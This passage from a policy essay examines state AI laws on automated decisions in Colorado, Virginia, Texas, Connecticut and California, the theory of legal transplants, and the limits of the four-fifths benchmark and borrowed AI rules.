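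The objection is reasonable, but without a presumption, applicants would have to prove what a reviewer was thinking. The October draft lets companies rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, which only they have. New York City's hiring law lets employers judge whether it covers them, and very few published an audit.

Business groups also want more time to comply, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser's department has said it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw notes that this statement does not bind future enforcement, and Weiser's second and final term ends in January 2027. The court order in xAI's suit also holds back enforcement for now. EPIC, a privacy group, testified in October that many of the draft rules would still let companies avoid responsibility for harm.

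The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of one full-time post. The department must report its enforcement actions to the legislature each January from 2028, but that duty expires at the start of 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports. They will count cases and warnings but not measure whether the notices helped anyone.

### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

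When Colorado passed the 2024 act, Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Catapults AG Weiser to National Policy Influence* (2024) compared its likely influence to the Brussels effect and called it the "Denver Effect". Several states took up similar bills, but none enacted the duty of care.

Virginia came closest to enacting a law like Colorado's on high-risk AI. Its Democratic legislature narrowly passed a closely related bill in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March, arguing that it would burden businesses and that existing law already covered discrimination.

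In Texas, the Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione proposed a broad bill in December 2024 with duties of care and impact assessments for high-risk systems. In March 2025 he replaced it with a much narrower one, which became law that June. It bans companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove intent. Governor Jared Polis had complained that Colorado's act, by contrast, ignored intent.

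Connecticut, where much of the text of Colorado's law originated, passed a law in 2026 that covers chatbots, watermarks and many other subjects but limits its rules on automated decisions to employment. O'Melveny's *State AI Regulatory Landscape Continues to Evolve* (2026) reports that employers must give notices from October 2027, but that workers get no right to human review. Employers cannot cite the software as a defence against a discrimination claim. Courts may consider how good, recent and broad an employer's bias testing was, and how the employer responded to the results.

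That list of factors closely follows California's 2025 employment regulations. Connecticut therefore gave up a general duty it had helped to invent and borrowed a hiring rule from California. Rachel Marmor, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told S&P Global that other states may copy individual parts of the Connecticut law, including its employment provisions.

### California's privacy rules

California instead reached general rules through its consumer privacy law. The state's regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's. Both cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and Colorado adds insurance and essential government services. California's rules apply only to businesses that its privacy law covers, such as those with more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, while Colorado's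 apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

The two definitions begin almost identically, with technology that processes personal information and uses computation. But California covers software that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, while Colorado covers software that helps make them. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked Colorado to move closer to California's threshold and warned of fragmented compliance.

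Suppose an employer gives a résumé score and the interviewers' scores equal weight. Colorado's August draft uses a similar case to show what a refusal notice should contain. California's rules would not apply if someone who understands the score considers it with the other evidence and can change the result. The score's weight would not bring it under New York City's hiring law either, because it does not outweigh the interviews.

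The difference probably reflects which existing laws each state drew on. California's test resembles the rule on "solely" automated decisions in European data protection law. Credit and discrimination law apply whether or not a person signed off on the refusal.

Where California's rules apply, a business must let people either opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result, whichever the business prefers. But it need not offer either when it uses a tool only to assess ability for a hiring or admission decision and the tool does so without unlawful discrimination. Many job applicants will therefore have no right to opt out.

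### Why Colorado retreated

Federal pressure is the most visible explanation, but the timing suggests that it isn't the only one. The replacement bill appeared a week after the Justice Department joined xAI's suit, and it dropped the duty that the department had attacked. Marmor said that many states avoided broad bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2026 because of federal pressure. But the replacement bill passed both chambers in eight days, which usually means that a bill was negotiated beforehand, and the governor's working group had already drafted a disclosure law. Virginia's veto and the narrowing in Texas both came in March 2025, nine months before President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

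Legislators also removed more than the federal equal protection argument required. They could have dropped only the duty to prevent unequal results and kept the impact assessments and risk programmes, which were expensive for companies and, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, among the most controversial parts of the 2024 act. The changes therefore fit industry pressure over cost better than they fit the lawsuit.

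The new act has no size threshold, although legislators concerned only with cost would have exempted small firms. Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told S&P Global that the act is unlikely to cover much less of what companies do, although the burdens are lighter. Notices can also be expensive. In one of the draft's examples, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, which leaves 77 refusals to explain. If all 77 applicants asked for human review, the employer would have to read nearly all the applications the software was meant to screen. The act limits human review to what is "commercially reasonable" because of such cases.

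The argument that the act's design was flawed has better support than one might expect given its critics' interests. Polis, who signed the act, made this argument in 2024. Legislators also had to write exemptions or substitutes for insurers, lenders, schools, hospitals and medical devices, each of which already had a regulator or an established procedure. Goodwin reports that a bipartisan committee recommended the changes, and seven Republican senators sponsored the replacement, whereas the 2021 insurance law had passed on a party-line vote. Both parties could accept the refusal notice more easily because companies have to explain a decision but are not told which results to aim for.

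Colorado repealed the act before any company had to comply, so none of this shows that a duty to prevent discrimination fails in practice. The best available evidence on such a duty comes from the state's insurers, which have worked under the 2021 law since the commissioner's first rules took effect. Legislators elsewhere could study the insurers' results before deciding whether the idea was wrong or Colorado had extended it to too many fields at once.

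## When a borrowed rule does not fit

A legal transplant is a rule that lawmakers copy from one legal system or sector to another. Its fit depends on whether the harm it addresses exists in the new place, its technical terms still mean something there, and anyone can enforce it. Maryland's hiring law responded to a real harm, but its borrowed definitions may not cover the software that caused concern, and it has no penalty. A copy of Utah's AI sandbox would have clear terms and an agency could run it, but it would be little use in a state with few AI rules to waive.

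### The argument over legal transplants

Comparative lawyers have debated for fifty years how well laws transfer between societies. In *Legal Transplants*, first published in 1974, Watson (1993) argued that lawmakers mostly borrow laws rather than develop them from their own society's experience. Much of continental Europe's private law, for example, descends from Roman law. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt, in *Legal and Economic Discourses on Legal Transplants*, points out that Watson accepted that similar wording can work differently in two societies, and that he was mainly concerned with whether a rule existed, not how it operated.

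In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) compared moving laws between countries to moving parts between cars or bodies. A mechanic can fit a carburettor to another car without worrying about rejection, but a surgeon transplanting a kidney cannot, and he thought most laws lay somewhere between the two. Montesquieu had written in the eighteenth century that one nation's laws would suit another only by great coincidence, because climate, religion, trade and government all shaped them. Kahn-Freund thought life in industrial countries had since become much more alike, leaving political power as the main obstacle. On this view, lawmakers should ask whether a foreign rule depends on institutions or interest groups that their own country lacks.

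He noted that divorce law, which one would expect to follow local religion and custom, was converging quickly, and that England had borrowed even details from Australia and New Zealand. Yet British lawyers, who accepted international rules on shipping documents, resisted the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques, partly because Britain had successfully codified its own law on both in 1882.

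One of Kahn-Freund's examples now looks weaker. Britain's race relations law took the term "national origin" from the US Civil Rights Act, and he suggested that it might mean something very different in a country without America's long history of immigration. He cited a 1972 case in which the House of Lords let a council keep a Polish citizen off its housing list because the term did not cover citizenship. But in November 1973, a few months after his lecture, the US Supreme Court held that the American term did not cover citizenship either.

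*The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (Legrand, 1997) rejected the idea that rules can be transplanted between legal systems. In Legrand's view, a rule consists of its words and the meaning that a legal culture gives them, so only the words can cross a border. Lawyers elsewhere read them with their own assumptions and end up with a different rule. Watson thought that he and Legrand were partly using "transplant" in different senses, and that seems right. A rule's wording clearly can move, and Legrand's objection concerns what courts, companies and officials then do with it. South African courts, for instance, need not follow European rulings on the words that the country's data protection act took from the EU.

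Taken strictly, Legrand's view gives lawmakers no way to tell a good borrowing from a bad one, since every rule changes when it is borrowed. Kahn-Freund's question about power is more useful, and it applies between sectors as well as between countries. Republican states adopted limits on insurers' use of AI probably because doctors wanted them. No equally influential profession would be asking a legislature to apply the same limit to hiring.

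### Forty-nine legal systems

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tried to measure whether fit matters. They examined how 49 non-socialist countries had acquired their modern legal systems, in most cases during the nineteenth century. Ten, including France, Britain and the United States, had largely developed their own. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, and the researchers divided these countries into two groups.

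They called 11 countries "receptive", because these had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles. Japan, for example, compared French and German models over several decades and left room for local custom. They called the other 28 "unreceptive". Colombia, for example, copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly.

The outcome was an index of "legality", which combines five ratings for 1980–95: the efficiency of the courts, the rule of law, the absence of corruption, a low risk that the government would seize property, and a low risk that it would break contracts. The index averaged 16.05, with a standard deviation of 4.32. After controlling for French legal influence and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, unreceptive countries scored about 3.0 points (0.7 standard deviations) lower than countries that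 had developed their own law. Receptive countries scored as high as the originators.

Unreceptive countries had laws that were about as good on paper as those of receptive countries, but the laws worked less well. On a count of shareholders' legal rights, receptive countries averaged 3.27 and unreceptive countries 2.89, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.49). Unreceptive countries averaged higher on creditors' rights.

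Berkowitz and colleagues also estimated the effect on income. Each extra point of legality went with a rise of 0.329 in the logarithm of income per head, so three fewer points mean a fall of about 0.99. An unreceptive country would therefore have 63 percent less income per head than it otherwise would (e^−0.99 is 0.37). It is hard to believe that borrowing alone had this effect, and the way the researchers sorted the countries is doubtful for several reasons.

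Countries were coded as receptive or unreceptive to borrowed law long after everyone knew which ones had effective courts, so hindsight may have influenced doubtful cases. Singapore, Hong Kong and South Korea all count as unreceptive, although they have had some of the most effective governments in Asia. Hong Kong's ordinance of 1844 applied English law except where local circumstances made it unsuitable, which sounds like adaptation. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as receptive because settlers already knew English law, but the settlers also brought money, schooling and political connections. By the start of 1994, only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so it is hard to separate how a country borrowed its law from how wealthy it was.

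The researchers checked some of the doubtful codes by counting Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive and, in a separate test, treating Finland, Norway and the United States as receptive borrowers. The main result held after both changes, and it was slightly stronger with a different set of legality ratings for 1997–98. Bakardjieva Engelbrekt finds the study more convincing than rival research that ranks countries by legal family, because many countries have mixed several foreign influences. But coding each country by how it first acquired a modern legal system has some of the same weakness.

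The study supports the modest conclusion that borrowers do better when they adapt a law or already understand it. Its estimates should not be applied to a single AI rule, because the countries it examined received whole legal systems, often through conquest. The study recommends borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on information and training before adopting the law.

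### The four-fifths benchmark outside hiring

American officials invented the four-fifths benchmark to help decide which employers to investigate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces it to guidance that California issued in 1972. By one account, the drafters chose it as a compromise between a group that wanted 70 percent and a group that wanted 90. They also wanted to spare enforcement staff a statistical test that few of them could run. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the benchmark.

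This history gives no reason to use the 0.8 benchmark for loans or insurance policies, and the main federal fair lending regulations do not mention it. But Watkins and Chen found that popular software for checking the fairness of AI treats the benchmark as a general measure of "disparate impact". A developer can therefore run a credit model through the software and get a pass.

The table compares a hiring tool and a loan model that each assess 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Both systems have the same impact ratio, which is the women's selection rate divided by the men's.

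| | Hiring tool | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Women accepted | 85 | 765 |
| Impact ratio | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Men refused | 900 | 100 |
| Women refused | 915 | 235 |
| Women's refusal rate divided by men's | 1.02 | 2.35 |
| Extra women accepted if their rate matched the men's | 15 | 135 |

Both cases pass the benchmark. That seems reasonable in the hiring case, because a tool that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap at least this large by chance about a quarter of the time. In the lending case, the gap would almost never appear by chance, and women are more than twice as likely as men to be turned down. The benchmark compares acceptance rates, and acceptances are rare in hiring but common in lending. A lender that approved 98 percent of men could refuse up to 21.6 percent of women, nearly 11 times the men's rate, and still pass.

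The four-fifths rule can also flag a difference of a single hire. If an employer hires three of 50 men and two of 50 women, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.67, below the rule's 0.8 threshold, but hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. Raghavan and Kim (2024) conclude in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule often flags harmless practices and misses ones that deserve scrutiny.

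The benchmark fits insurance even less well, because insurers often accept people and then charge them different prices. If an insurer accepted everyone and charged one group 25 percent more, the impact ratio would still be 1.0. A test that Colorado's insurance regulator drafted for life insurers in 2023 looked at approvals and premiums separately. It flagged statistically significant gaps in approval rates of five percentage points or more. The loan model in the table, with a gap of 13.5 points, would fail such a test.

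Applying New York City's whole audit to consumer credit would also require data on race and sex that lenders generally do not have. Federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants for this information, except for mortgages, and the city's law forbids auditors to estimate it. The harm also occurs in lending, and bank examiners could enforce a rule against it, but the rule needs different terms. Watkins and Chen describe one alternative from fair lending practice, in which regulators may ask a lender to show that no less discriminatory model would have served its business adequately.

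### Checking a model that someone else built

The 2011 American guidance on model risk was written for models that turn a borrower's data into a number. A bank that bought a model was supposed to get evidence from the vendor, test the model on its own customers, and plan for the day the vendor withdrew it. All of this is harder when a bank rents a general-purpose AI model over the internet.

Reviewers usually cannot see the training data or parameters, so they can hardly judge whether the model's design is sound. The supplier can change or retire the model, which leaves the bank with test results for a model it no longer uses. Comparing predictions with outcomes is also difficult. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, but no later event shows whether a summary of a customer's complaint was good, so a person has to judge it.

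Banks can still test one use at a time. If a bank uses the model to read incomes off payslips, staff can compare 500 of its answers with their own readings. But if the bank had 40 such uses, staff would have to check 20,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, that would take about 667 hours, and they would have to repeat the work whenever the supplier made a significant change. The bank could use another AI model to do the checking, but it would have to validate that one too.

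Validation by a bank works much better for a particular use of a purchased model than for the model itself. It also misses a risk that banks share. If 30 banks rely on one supplier, each can pass its own validation while the same hidden fault affects them all. Bank supervisors can examine a bank more easily than its supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. However, it deals with outages and security more than with the quality of a model's answers. American agencies avoided the problem by leaving generative AI out of their new guidance.

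### Countries with small regulators

The EU AI Act relies on standards bodies, testing organisations, national inspectors and a central office that can examine the most capable models. A country that copies the text does not get these institutions, and copying the Act's fines does not make them likely to be enforced.

A regulator with four people investigating automated decisions, each working 220 days a year and spending 40 days on a case, could finish 22 cases a year. If 1,000 companies used automated decision systems, the average company could expect an investigation about once in 45 years. With a fine of $100,000 for every violation found, ignoring the rule would cost a company an average of $2,200 a year, probably less than an audit. Complaints would direct the investigators to some of the worst cases, but only if people knew that software had made the decisions about them. Rich places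 can have this problem too. Colorado, for example, has a small budget for its new act.

In medicine, a small regulator can borrow another agency's decisions as well as its rules. Australia accepts EU certificates as evidence for many devices, and Singapore offers a shorter review for devices that certain foreign agencies have already approved. A country that copied the AI Act could not do this for hiring software, because most sellers assess their own compliance and there would be no foreign official's decision to accept. It might do better to require something outsiders can check, such as a public notice, or to let applicants sue, if its courts work well enough.

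### Copying the EU AI Act's weaknesses

In *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) expects the Act to have only a limited reach as a global standard. In an earlier article, Almada and Anca Radu argue that the influence it does have could do harm, which they call the "Brussels side effect".

Almada and Radu start from the EU's lack of a general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The EU can regulate its internal market, so it wrote the AI Act largely as a product safety law. Product safety law traditionally measures a risk by multiplying how likely a harm is by how severe it is. This works for a battery that may catch fire, but they argue that it works badly for harms to rights, which may be hard to quantify or may build up from many small acts. The Act also leaves the technical detail to companies and private standards bodies, so unelected people settle questions about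 rights.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can mislead when applied to hiring software, because the total can be the same whether the errors are spread across many people or all fall on one. Suppose 100 qualified people each apply to the same 40 employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 1 percent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, there will be about 40 wrong rejections among the 4,000 applications, and about six people will suffer more than one. If all the employers use the same tool and it always misjudges the same person, there will also be 40 wrong rejections, but that person will receive all of them.

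Almada and Radu think the weakness can spread in two ways. Companies and the public may assume that any system that complies with the Act respects people's rights, and stop looking for other problems. Governments may also copy the Act, including limits that come from the EU's treaties, although their own constitutions would let them do more. They think copying by governments is the less likely of the two.

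The evidence so far supports their last point better than their claim of harm. Brazil's bill borrowed the EU's categories but added a list of rights for people affected by AI. The EU's final text also includes a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, which answers part of their objection. They also worried that the EU would steer the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, towards the same approach in its AI treaty. The treaty, which countries began signing in September 2024, kept its broad principles on human rights and democracy, though it gives governments a good deal of choice over how to apply them to private companies. There is no clear example yet of a country that ended up with weaker protection because it copied the AI Act.

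In *The Sound and Fury of Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Kelley and Rogers similarly feared that other states might copy Colorado's 2024 act "warts and all". No other state enacted the act's central duty.

### Whether a bad fit is worth having

The best-supported reply to all this is that legislatures can amend what they copy. In Berkowitz and colleagues' data, countries that adapted foreign law or already knew it did as well as those that wrote their own, and the sponsors of New York State's version of the city's hiring law spotted its main loophole before copying the law. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different means to a shared goal, compare results and revise.

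Amending a borrowed rule helps only if lawmakers know why the rule was there. When Colombia copied the Spanish commercial code, it dropped the requirement that the state approve new corporations, which was still common in Europe. It introduced the requirement when it revised the code at the end of the century, after most other countries had relaxed theirs. Berkowitz and colleagues found nothing in the legislative records to explain either change.

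Another reply is that shared definitions lower costs for companies that operate in many jurisdictions. This is plausible for medical devices and general-purpose models, which companies sell in much the same form everywhere, but there are few figures on how much companies save. The saving also depends on the definitions having the same effect in each law. California's and Colorado's similar definitions of automated decision technology cover different software, so a vendor still has to check both.

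The claim that a poor rule beats none has the weakest support. Berkowitz and colleagues cannot test it because every country in their sample had a formal legal system, and they say they can only speculate about how the borrowers would have developed without foreign law. In American hiring, the alternative to a poor AI rule is existing discrimination law, which Kelley and Rogers stress already applies to decisions that employers make with AI. Kelley represents employers and Rogers runs a division of the US Labor Department, and their recommendations include federal pre-emption and a moratorium on new AI laws, but they are right on this point. Applicants can already sue under discrimination law, and a bias audit that few employers publish adds little to that protection.

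A weak rule may be more useful where there was no earlier law to rely on. South Africa's regulator was slow to impose its first fine, but it could not have imposed one without the data protection act. The case for adopting a weak rule is strongest when the rule creates an agency that can grow. It is much weaker when a company can comply by publishing a reassuring number, because a loan applicant who reads that a model scored 0.85 cannot tell that it refuses women more than twice as often as men.
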